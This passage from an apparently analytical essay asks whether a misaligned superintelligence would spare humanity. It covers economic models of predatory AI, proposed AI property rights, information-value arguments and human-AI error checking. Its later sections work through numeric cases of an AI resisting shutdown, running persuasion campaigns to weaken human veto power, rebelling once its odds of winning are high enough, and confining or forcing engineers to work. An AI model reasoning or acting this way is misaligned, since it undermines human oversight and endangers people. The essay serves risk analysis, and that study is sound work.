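where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute that it would take to replicate everyone's work, and v is the output from one unit of compute. People and compute no longer multiply each other's output. A worker just adds to the total, as a few more processors would, and earns the value of the compute saved. If replicating an hour of a plumber's work takes 2 units of compute, and a unit produces $10 of output, the plumber earns $20 an hour. The wage is the same whether the economy is the size of today's or a million times larger. People who do supplementary work that machines have left to them earn less than it would cost to replicate that work, because otherwise machines would do it too.

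Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. All today's computers can perform about 10²¹, by the estimates he cites, and the eventual total could be 10⁵⁴. Even at the high estimate for the brain, ten billion brains would make up about one part in 10²⁶ of that total. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

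A system wouldn't necessarily discard people just because their work makes up a tiny share of the economy. A system that won't give up one part in two billion of the Sun's energy has the same reason not to throw away a plumber's $20 an hour. It would compare the $20 with what it could make from the resources that keep the plumber alive. If the plumber died, the system would lose at most the compute needed to replace the work, and Restrepo's result implies that this amount stops growing. If the land and energy the plumber uses become more valuable as the economy grows, they will eventually be worth more to the system than the plumber's work.

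Restrepo also reaches a hopeful result, that workers' total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. A group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much to stay. But a zone needs land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on such scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the possible harm is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own these resources and would receive the income. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes the resources from their owners, which his model assumes.

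People's work may also lose its value suddenly. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and workers move to the tasks that remain. If compute is plentiful and only the method is missing, machines take over a task as soon as someone finds out how. When workers lose their last task this way, their pay drops at once from the high wages they earned as the only ones who could do it to the cost of the compute that would replace them. A system's strong reason to protect a group of specialists might therefore almost disappear within a month.

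### Predators with a reason to hold back

An AI that could steal from people without punishment might still leave them something. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies economists' work on bandits and autocrats to a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. The system buys the zinc if people can punish theft, for example by cutting off its electricity, and would lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish and asks what else might restrain it.

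One possibility is that several equally strong systems control different territories and people can move between them. If the local system takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The local system might do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose that stealing everything brings it 10 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while skimming brings 6 every year. Write δ for how much the system values next year's income relative to this year's. Skimming is at least as good if

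δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

or δ ≥ ½. People still lose zinc every year and get nothing for it, but they lose less than they would by staying under a system that took everything.

Competition protects people better in Thompson's model than in Lo and Zhao's model of repair, where rival systems on the same power grid each leave the care of the grid's engineers to the others. People in Thompson's model take part of their output with them when they leave, so the system that mistreats them bears the loss. This protection ends if their output becomes negligible, because a rival would then gain nothing by letting them in.

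People may be unable to leave for a rival AI system, perhaps because one system rules everywhere or because the rivals collude. Thompson argues that such a system would have a reason not to take everything, because it has a stake in what the people it rules produce. This stake is called an encompassing interest, an idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. If the system takes all the zinc this year, people have little reason to produce more next year, and perhaps no means to. It would therefore tax them and leave enough to keep them working.

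Suppose that people produce 100 units if the system takes nothing, and that each percentage point of tax lowers production by one unit. A tax of 10% raises 9 units, and so does a tax of 90%. The system gets the most, 25 units, from a tax of 50%. Production has then fallen by half, and people keep only 25 units. A self-interested system would therefore avoid ruining people completely, but it would accept a great deal of damage to increase its own revenue.

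In Thompson's model, the condition for taxing is the same as for skimming. If theft brings 10 in the first year and 2 in each later year, while taxes bring 6 every year, the system taxes when its discount factor δ is at least ½. He expects a digital system to be patient enough because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against trying to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future, since an impatient ruler plunders. A patient ruler might commit itself to fixed taxes or a hard limit on its share so that people would invest more.

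The people the system rules would have no say in any of this. Thompson allows that it might own them as slaves, but argues that it would still provide food, education and healthcare if these raised the value it could extract over time. He writes that its self-interest would be a "shield against gratuitous cruelty", but this would not protect people from cruelty that raised output. Its stake in total output would also give it no reason to feed people who will never produce more than they eat, unless neglecting them would make others work less.

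Thompson argues that human output would be valuable to the system because of comparative advantage. The system could mine zinc better than people can, but it has more valuable things to do, such as designing nanomachines. He also assumes that plundering people leaves the system with less in later years than taxing them would. That assumption fails if human output becomes small compared with what the system could produce in people's place. If the system could put its own mines on people's land and earn 7 a year instead of 2, removing them would bring it 10 in the first year and 7 a year afterwards, compared with 6 a year from taxing them. Removal would then be better however patient the system was.

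Patience can even make a system more likely to remove people. Suppose removing them wiped out everything the system gained in the first year. It would lose a year's taxes, worth 6, and earn an extra 1 in every later year. A system that valued next year at half of this year (δ = 0.5) would go on taxing, but one with δ above 6/7, or about 0.86, would remove them. Thompson's warning about impatient AI therefore applies only while people produce more than the system could produce without them.

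A system might also have no long-term stake, for example because many systems have uncertain claims to the same people and each expects only one chance to take from them. People who expect theft produce only enough to live on, so even in this seemingly worst case there is no mined zinc to steal. The system can take the little they have, leave them alone, or pay in advance for zinc. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, where traders dealt with bandits on credit.

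Suppose the system gets 5 from zinc it has paid for, 3 from ignoring people and doing something else, and 1 from robbing people who have almost nothing. The zinc arrives later, so it counts for less. If the system values the delayed zinc at 60% of its full value or more, it pays in advance. In the model, people then deliver the zinc because the system would otherwise take what little they had. If the system values the delayed zinc at less than 60%, it ignores people and they stay poor.

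Thompson writes that people are worse off in this case than under taxation, but in his own payoffs they get their best possible result when the system pays in advance, the same result as in ordinary trade. Taxation is better for them only if the system is too impatient to give credit. The good result also depends on the system being unable to force people to mine. A system that could stay and supervise forced labour wouldn't have to pay, though it would then have more of a long-term stake than this case allows. If human output becomes negligible, the system has nothing worth buying on credit, and in Thompson's model it then ignores people. That is safe for them only if it doesn't want their land or energy either.

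He also considers a self-sufficient system that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People might pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. But if their work and goods are worthless to the system, they would have nothing to pay it with.

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if punishment, escape and the system's own patience all fail to restrain it. His model supports this as long as what people keep producing is worth more to the system than other uses of their land, energy and materials. Otherwise, a patient system that nobody can punish may do more harm than an impatient one.

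### Contracts and property for AI systems

A legal system might make trade more advantageous than conflict before AI becomes too strong for people to resist. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their proposal concerns systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Such systems might win a fight against humanity but would run a serious risk by starting one.

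Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI, expecting this, has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game between two players, with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
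| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AI systems is a fragile solution, even though it gives them less to fear. Suppose the law shifts 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it doesn't fight back. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting an AI that doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would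 need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the law, because humans could gain by repealing it.

Contracts avoid this problem because both parties gain from them. People could give an AI computing time to use for its own goals in return for a cancer treatment, and then keep making deals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, unlike a contract not to destroy each other, which would be useless because the victim of a breach would not be left to sue. Together, the deals could be worth more than a victory that ended trade permanently. With the payoffs above, a side would have to expect more than 2,000 from future deals to prefer peace to a surprise attack. A hundred deals worth 25 each would be enough. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and once it has something to lose, courts can deter it with fines.

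If trade adds 2,500 to the payoff from peace and changes nothing else, though, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Trade makes peace worth keeping only if each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein claim that repeated trade can make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the other side does. But cooperation would then need a higher payoff than fighting back even when the other side attacks. They also describe another way the law could help. Even if it couldn't restrain either side by force, it could lead both to expect peace, much as a rule about which side of the road to use helps drivers who want to avoid a crash.

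They also discuss the objection that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to defeat people. They think the incentive to keep trading is strong enough that, wherever the rights had any effect, the rights would do more good than harm. They accept that a system able to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking.

Another objection is that human work may become worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some tasks, and that even if AI surpasses them at everything, its time may become so valuable that it pays people to do the less important jobs. This is Ricardo's argument, and it has the same gap. As the AI's time becomes more valuable, so may the land and energy it could use if people were gone. Property law can solve this by requiring the AI to rent the land instead of seizing it, but only while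 the AI has reason to obey the law.

The expectation that human work will lose its value could also cause conflict early. Salib and Goldstein warn that a side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has reason to attack first. They think trade avoids this danger because both sides gain from it, which holds if the gains are going to last. Suppose both sides expect that in thirty years human work will be worth less than human land, and that the AI will be strong enough to take the land. People would then have reason to shut the AI down while they still could, and the AI would have reason to expect this.

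## Humans as a source of knowledge and diversity

A system that no longer needed human labour might still learn from people or use them to catch its mistakes. People can be useful in either way even if their labour is worth almost nothing, so these reasons for keeping them could outlast those based on repair and trade.

### The complexity argument

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an online essay that its author labels speculative, argues that a superintelligence with almost any goal would spare humanity because destroying it would destroy information.

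The essay begins by treating learning as compression. Suppose the data-centre system has stored a million temperature readings. Once it learns that pumps run hot for a few days before they fail, it can replace most of the readings with that rule, which takes less space and predicts the next failure. The essay defines intelligence as the quality of this compressed picture of the world. A better picture means more accurate beliefs, which help with any goal, so every system has reason to improve its picture.

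To do that, the system needs patterns it has not yet compressed. According to the essay, it can't get them from simulations, because a simulation only works out the consequences of rules the system already has. New patterns have to come from outside, and human civilisation is the richest known source, since most of the universe is empty space, and stars and gas planets are fairly simple. The essay compares human civilisation to Potosí, the great silver mine in what is now Bolivia.

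An AI system trying to fill the universe with paperclips might fear meeting a rival trying to fill it with screwdrivers. It couldn't tell in advance which patterns would help it win, so it would keep humanity in case it contained some of them. The essay ranks preserving humanity below the system's own survival. Once people could no longer threaten it, though, the system would expand elsewhere and watch the Earth without interfering, because its influence would spoil what it was trying to learn. People might never find out that it had escaped.

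Inferring usefulness from compression is reasonable, but some things are more useful to understand than others. A paperclip maker gains more from understanding steel than from understanding cricket, and studying either takes time and hardware. Cricket might one day help it against the screwdriver maker, which gives cricket some value, but the system has to compare that value with what it could gain from other uses of the cricket grounds.

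### What simulation can teach

Classical information theory gives some support to the claim that simulation yields nothing new, because a fixed calculation on existing data can't meaningfully add information. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is misleading for any learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, using the rules but no human games. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so with unlimited computation AlphaZero would have had nothing to learn, yet it learned almost everything it knew about how to win from self-play.

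Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It excludes noise that the learner can't predict, and computation alone can increase it. If a system can't work out every implication of what it already knows, those implications may be most of what it has left to learn. The essay dismisses simulation as merely discovering them.

The essay's claim has a partial defence. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulated crisis, but a learner that already has the simulator's code may learn far less. A superintelligence would have the code of its own simulators. However, AlphaZero also had the rules, and it still needed an enormous amount of computation to work out how to play well.

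Simulation fails when the answer doesn't follow from information the system already has. Self-play, for example, would never reveal what the people of a particular valley call a particular plant. Human civilisation is full of facts like this, so the essay is right that destroying it would lose information that no system could regenerate. But the argument works only if some of that information is also useful for making paperclips, and the name of the plant probably isn't.

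### Recording, sampling and rearranging people

Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2023 when he described the plans of his AI company, xAI. He thought a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because the world is more interesting with people in it. Musk wanted curiosity to be the AI's final goal, while in the essay knowledge is only an instrumental goal.

Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. He suggested that a curious AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, or it might scan everybody and get rid of the originals. His objections are an even bigger problem for the essay's argument, because a system that studies people only to make paperclips will stop as soon as other research helps it more.

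A scan would miss everything people would have done afterwards, so the system might prefer to keep a living sample. A random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to measure how common something is to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, whether the population is one million or eight billion. But the system would need about 3 million people, or about 0.04% of those now alive, to have a 95% chance of including a trait that one person in a million has. Some patterns, such as those of languages and stock markets, depend on whole societies, so the system might keep several cities, but everyone else would be unprotected.

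The system might also find something more informative than people. One of the essay's readers asked how likely it was that a happy and mostly undisturbed human society was the best arrangement of molecules for generating new patterns. The reader suggested that humans forced to be creative, a more compliant engineered species, or a carefully designed chaotic machine might do better. Alexander noted that by some definitions random noise is more complex than people. Epiplexity avoids that problem, since noise contains no structure to learn, but an engineered species could still be more informative than people.

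The essay's defence was that interfering with people would contaminate the data, much as a language model's output contaminates the next model's training data. But scientists routinely interfere with what they study, and giving a drug to half of a group of patients can reveal effects that nobody would find by watching. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a curious superintelligence that leaves poverty in place to see what people do in extreme conditions, and stops ageing for only some people to study a society with an immortal elite.

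If the system decided not to interfere with humans, it would also have little reason to help them. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity but left civilisation intact would not destroy humanity as a source of information, and might give the system more to learn.

The value of watching people could also decline. Suppose it brings the system 100 units in the first century and half as much in each later century. Using the Earth's materials for something else would bring 5 units a century. Watching people still brings 6.25 units in the fifth century but only about 3.1 in the sixth, so the system stops keeping them. The decline might be slower than this because human culture keeps producing new things. But as the system becomes able to work out more for itself, less of what people invent will be new to it.

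The essay's evidence is that humanity, as it has grown more powerful, has started to protect the Nicobar islanders from contact, sterilise Mars probes and support a strong environmental movement. The Mars probes are the best example, because contamination could ruin the search for life there. The other two owe a lot to concern for the islanders and for nature, which the AI system in the essay doesn't have. Growing human power has also driven many species to extinction.

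### Training on machine-made data

Researchers can test the argument's comparison with language models. Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse over the generations, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model generates 1,000 sentences as training data for its successor. The phrase has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences won't learn it or pass it on.

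For data that follow a bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that errors compound if each generation replaces all the real data with synthetic data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that many of the most alarming results assume all existing data is deleted after each model is trained, which no AI company does. If synthetic data is instead added to the real data, the average error doesn't grow without limit, even if the real share falls towards zero, though some of the proofs require that AI output doesn't grow too fast. In one experiment they discuss, researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. Its error rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

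Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that even when a model trained on accumulated synthetic data avoids collapse, it can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

Training language models on a mix of human-written and machine-written text can work better than using either alone. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third machine-rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks gave clearly worse results in many subjects.

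Checking the synthetic data also helps. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a second model scored the output and researchers trained only on what passed. Performance improved and then declined when each round of training used the same amount of data, but it mostly kept rising when the amount grew from round to round. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that starts from a verified set, such as human data, and adds only synthetic examples that a strong labeller has verified.

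Today's developers still have good reason to want fresh human data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) argues that real data which earlier models haven't seen is the main reason to train new ones. But a system can prevent the worst kinds of collapse with an archive of human data, which gives it no reason to keep the people who wrote it alive. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies already have such an archive.

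In these experiments, "real data" means data from whatever the model is supposed to describe. For a language model, that is mostly human writing, which only people can supply. An AI that makes paperclips needs measurements of furnaces and ore, which it could take with its own instruments. The experiments therefore support the essay's claim that a system learning only from itself can lose information about the world, but they don't show that the missing information has to come from people.

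### Different minds as a hedge

People might also be useful because they make different mistakes from machines. Copies of one AI model can share a blind spot, much as the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model can fail together. Suppose a system gets one decision in 100 wrong. A copy that checks its work makes the same mistakes and catches none of them. A human who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces the error rate to one decision in 500. The human could be much worse than the system at making the decisions and still be a valuable check.

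Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if a superintelligence gained something from hearing varied opinions, they write, it could do better by building many kinds of artificial adviser that differed from one another more than people do and needed much less energy. On another page of the site, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people would be an inefficient way for a system that cares only about truth to produce truths.

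Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on whether a system could tell that its new minds were different enough. An AI reviewer might miss only 5% of mistakes in general but 30% of the system's, because the system unknowingly built its own false assumption into the reviewer. A human who missed 20% of the system's mistakes would then be the better check. The system could test its reviewers by planting errors, but only errors of kinds it had thought of. It could also train minds on different data, let them develop separately, or consult a rival's AI. With enough time, one of these methods would probably work better than asking people, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't show how the system would know when it had succeeded.

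Until it did, keeping some humans would be a precaution that required few resources. But the system would not need many, because the thousandth human reviewer would add very little to the first 999. Humans and AI systems are also less independent than they are in the example, because AI systems learn from human writing and people learn from AI systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think people arrive at such arguments by starting from a pleasant outcome, such as AI keeping us around, and then inventing reasons why an AI might want it. They say people should instead ask what the AI wants and how it could get more of that using few resources. This is a fair criticism of the complexity essay, which considers what a system would lose by destroying humanity but hardly considers what else the system could do with the same matter.

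Still, an argument can be correct even if wishful thinking led someone to it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than ones in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. This argument has the weakness that Thorstad found in counting shuffled reward functions, since we can't infer how likely each scenario is from how many there are. Their comparison of costs is a better argument because it doesn't depend on counting scenarios.

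### What human-AI teams achieve

Yudkowsky and Soares cite chess and medical diagnosis as evidence. In chess, a human with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. They say doctors using AI often do worse at diagnosis than the AI by itself. They give no figures for either, but two meta-analyses, each combining the results of many experiments, find the same pattern across a wide range of tasks.

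Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the earlier analysis in 2024. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that it covered 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations, which makes scores on different tasks comparable. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, human or AI, by 0.23. Teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the human, but fell 0.54 short when it was the AI.

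Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. The gap shrank to 0.20 when they left out eight experiments with unusual results. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

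Results vary a lot around the averages, and the automated method could have introduced errors. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from a different model family agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. Even so, the two analyses got similar results from almost entirely different sets of studies.

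A human-AI team can do worse than the AI alone, even when the human knows things that the AI doesn't. In one judgement task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the human alone 55%, and the team 69%. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time, so the team would have had the right answer available far more often than it chose it. People don't always recognise when to trust the AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which they discounted the AI's advice when it was right.

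A far more capable system could avoid this problem by asking for people's opinions and ignoring most of them. It would lose only the time spent asking and the resources spent supporting people, so the poor results of today's human-AI teams don't show that human advice would be worthless to it. But the more accurate the system is, the fewer mistakes its advisers could correct. If an AI is right 73% of the time, an adviser who is independently right 55% of the time could correct at most 15% of its answers. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the same adviser could correct at most 0.055%, or about one answer in 1,800. Those corrections could still be worth having if a single mistake would ruin the whole project and the system could recognise good advice.

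The experiments can't measure the errors that matter most to the hedging argument. Researchers need to know the right answer already to score a team, but a human would be most valuable to a superintelligence for noticing a false belief shared by the system, all its copies and every mind it had designed.

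## When useful people are also a threat

Some of the skills that make people useful to an AI system also let them threaten it. A reviewer who could catch a superintelligence's false beliefs would have to see what it was doing, understand it, and be able to stop it, so the reviewer could also switch it off. A technician who can replace a pump can also pull out a cable. Engineers who can build the system's next processors can build a rival to run on them, and developers who can retrain a model to correct its errors can also retrain it to pursue different goals. A system deciding whether to protect such people has to weigh their usefulness against the threat they pose.

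### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to overrule an AI system, which he calls a veto, hinders almost any goal the system might have. People can change the system's goal, or limit, suspend or shut down the system, at any time and for any reason, including fear, mercy or boredom. A system with a long project has to keep running with the same goal until the project is finished, so it expects to achieve less if people might use the veto.

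A system that would achieve X without a veto can expect to achieve X − vL, where v is the probability that people veto its project and L is the average loss if they do. If X is 100, v is 10%, and L is 60, the expected result is 94. This is true whether the system is making paperclips or proving theorems, and in either case it would gain if people became less likely to intervene.

Clark describes four responses. The system can comply and accept the loss. It can make itself indispensable so nobody wants to switch it off, though people may respond by building a substitute. It can influence people so they see fewer reasons to intervene. It can also remove people, or at least their ability to intervene, but a failed attempt is the surest way to provoke the veto.

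If the system removes people, it also loses whatever they supply. Suppose the project could be worth at most 80 without human repairs. Even if removal were certain to succeed and took no effort, the system would end up with 80 instead of the 94 it gets by complying. If better robots raised the 80 to 98, removal might be the better choice, depending on the odds of success. Suppose the attempt uses up 0.5 and a failure leaves the system with only 10. With a 90% chance of success, the system expects about 89, so it should still comply. With a 99% chance, it expects about 97, which is more than it gets by complying.

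An AI system can benefit from influencing people even when it wouldn't benefit from removing them. Suppose a campaign of persuasion also takes 0.5, has an even chance of cutting the probability of a veto from 10% to 4%, and has a 1% chance of provoking a veto. On average, the campaign leaves the system about 0.8 better off than complying, even if it still needs people for every repair. A system that depends on people may therefore keep them alive while still trying to weaken their control over it.

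Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If the chance of a veto were 1%, the system's expected loss would be just 0.6, and the same campaign would not be worth the effort. A system that people have little reason to stop may do best by complying.

The argument also assumes that the system sees no benefit in correction. If its overseers caught mistakes that would have lost it 8, their oversight would be worth more to it than the 6 it loses. Clark restricts his claim to agents that expect human intervention neither to teach them anything useful nor to catch their mistakes. But a system that merely overestimated its own reliability would see even its most useful critics only as a threat. Clark accepts that people disagree about how common such agents would be. He also excludes agents whose preferences have deliberate gaps, an idea behind one proposal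 for systems that don't resist shutdown.

### When cooperation stops paying

Shulman's 2010 analysis concerns an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. It has to compare what it expects from cooperating (C), from winning a conflict (W) and from losing one (F). If its chance of winning is p, it does better by rebelling when

pW + (1 − p)F > C

so p has to be greater than (C − F)/(W − F). Suppose cooperation is worth 60, victory 100 and defeat 0. The threshold is then 60%. With a 50% chance of winning, the system expects 50 from rebelling and cooperates. With a 70% chance it expects 70 and rebels, although its goals are the same and people have treated it no worse.

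The more useful people are to the system, the higher C is. If they were so useful that cooperation was worth 110, the system would have no reason to rebel even if it was certain to win. If they provided nothing and planned to delete the system next month, C would be as low as F, and any chance of winning would be worth taking.

Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can build reliably safe AI. The first is to build systems that people can satisfy with few resources. If a modest supply of computing time gives a system 95% of what it could get by winning, and defeat gives it nothing, it should rebel only if its chance of winning is above 95%. The second is for people to make credible commitments that bring the rewards of cooperation closer to those of victory, such as promising the system a share of future wealth. Credibility matters because a promise worth 90 is worth only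 45 to a system that sees an even chance of people breaking it and leaving the system with nothing. Neither approach restrains a system that is sure it would win and expects to get even slightly more by winning than by cooperating.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a similar idea to a weaker system, which mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers. It might do sloppy safety research because it also wants a high score. Giving it the score might let it concentrate on work that is hard to check. Under the proposal, developers would still rely first on avoiding unintended motives.

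A system also has more reason to disarm people if it places more value on the future. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that people may shut down, and derives a threshold for confronting them that depends on how much the agent values the future, the chance of shutdown and how much it would lose in a conflict. For example, suppose a system gains 1 unit of value now and 1 in every later year, with a 5% chance each year that people shut it down for good. If it values each year at 95% of the one before, its future is worth about 10.3 units with the threat of shutdown and 20 without it, so it would give up as much as 9.7 units to end the threat. If it values each year at half of the one before, it would give up less than 0.1.

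Rivals can lead an AI system to rebel even when it is likely to fail. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) points out that an AI preparing to take over may lose its chance if another AI moves first. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance next year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will have blocked it by then. Waiting leaves it with a 6% chance, so if cooperation offers it little, it does better by acting now. The system may only want enough independence to protect itself from stronger systems. Even a failed attempt could kill millions of people, and several weak systems might reason the same way.

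People and AI systems could also fight because they disagree about how strong each side is. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to argue that such disagreements will be especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the AI has an even chance of winning, the AI should accept any share above 40 and people should offer up to 60. If the AI puts its chance at 70% and people put it at 20%, the AI wants at least 60 and people will offer at most 30, so they can't agree on a split.

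Goldstein also expects both sides to have trouble making commitments, especially when power is shifting between them. A system that fears shutdown might promise to look after its programmers, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It could solve this by rewriting its own goals to give weight to the programmers' wishes. It would do this to save its original project, but from then on it would protect the programmers as a final goal, whether or not they were useful. But the programmers would need a way to check that the system had really rewritten its goals.

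Once an AI is powerful enough, the danger from people stops being a reason to kill them. A comment on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive would then be enough to save them, though the precautions that use the fewest resources might leave them with very little freedom.

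### The parable of the bees

Some people think this reasoning exaggerates the danger. In the parable of the bees, set in 10,000 BC, the bees' intellectuals warn that humans will become unimaginably powerful, may pursue goals that harm bees, and need watching. They are right that there is a risk, but they don't know that humans will one day understand pollination and want bees to flourish. The parable responds to one of Bostrom's, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl chick as their servant, which presumably ends badly.

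People who tell the parable argue that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three relationships. In mutualism, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. In avoidance, conflict is worse than staying apart, as when swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out. In indifference, the stronger side ignores the weaker one, as people ignore most plankton. Omohundro (2009) also noted in *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* that biologists and economists were putting more emphasis on cooperation alongside competition.

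These examples show that a large difference in power doesn't always lead to extermination. They are a poor guide to how often it would, because most of the species on the list live where people have little use for the space. An AI that needed land and electricity would compete for things we already use. Campanella (2024) describes a less comforting precedent, the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans, who developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The gorillas' future now depends largely on what humans do with their forests.

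Indifference can also be deadly. People who clear a rainforest usually have nothing against the plants and animals that die with it. Defenders of the parable accept this, and say the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. They suggest that an AI whose only goal was to master the board game Go might hardly affect us. But Omohundro's chess robot had an equally harmless goal and still stole computers.

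Their best argument is that a more capable system would need fewer resources to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to exterminate them, so greater capability doesn't favour any of these options. But the choice also depends on what the system gains from each one. Suppose that exterminating people would use 100 units of resources and free 20, while avoiding them would use 40 and free none. The system would lose 80 units by extermination and 40 by avoidance. If it became ten times more capable and each option used a tenth as much, it would gain 10 units by extermination and lose 4 by avoidance. Cooperation could still be better than both, but only if people kept producing enough.

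The defenders also accept that an AI might domesticate people, and ask whether that would be so bad. Bengal cats no longer have to find their own food, and their situation is hardly a catastrophe. But most owners keep a Bengal cat because they enjoy having it, so the cat's comfort is better evidence that affection protects animals than that usefulness does. Hens and dairy cows are a closer comparison, because people keep them for what they produce. Their owners decide when they breed, how they live and when they die, and a farmer can take excellent care of a herd without considering what the cows would prefer.

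Another difference is that humans might be able to switch off an AI system or change its goals, while bees have no comparable power over people. Bees can sting, but beekeepers protect themselves with suits and smoke, and the bees go on making honey. If bees could block human plans, beekeepers would have had a strong reason to take that power away while still collecting the honey.

### What protection would consist of

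An AI that wanted people's work without the risk they pose could protect them while treating them in very different ways. The invented figures below compare four ways of using a town of engineers by how much each advances the system's goal.

| | Output | Upkeep and guarding | Risk to the system | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cooperation | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Confinement | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
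| Keeping only the best tenth | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

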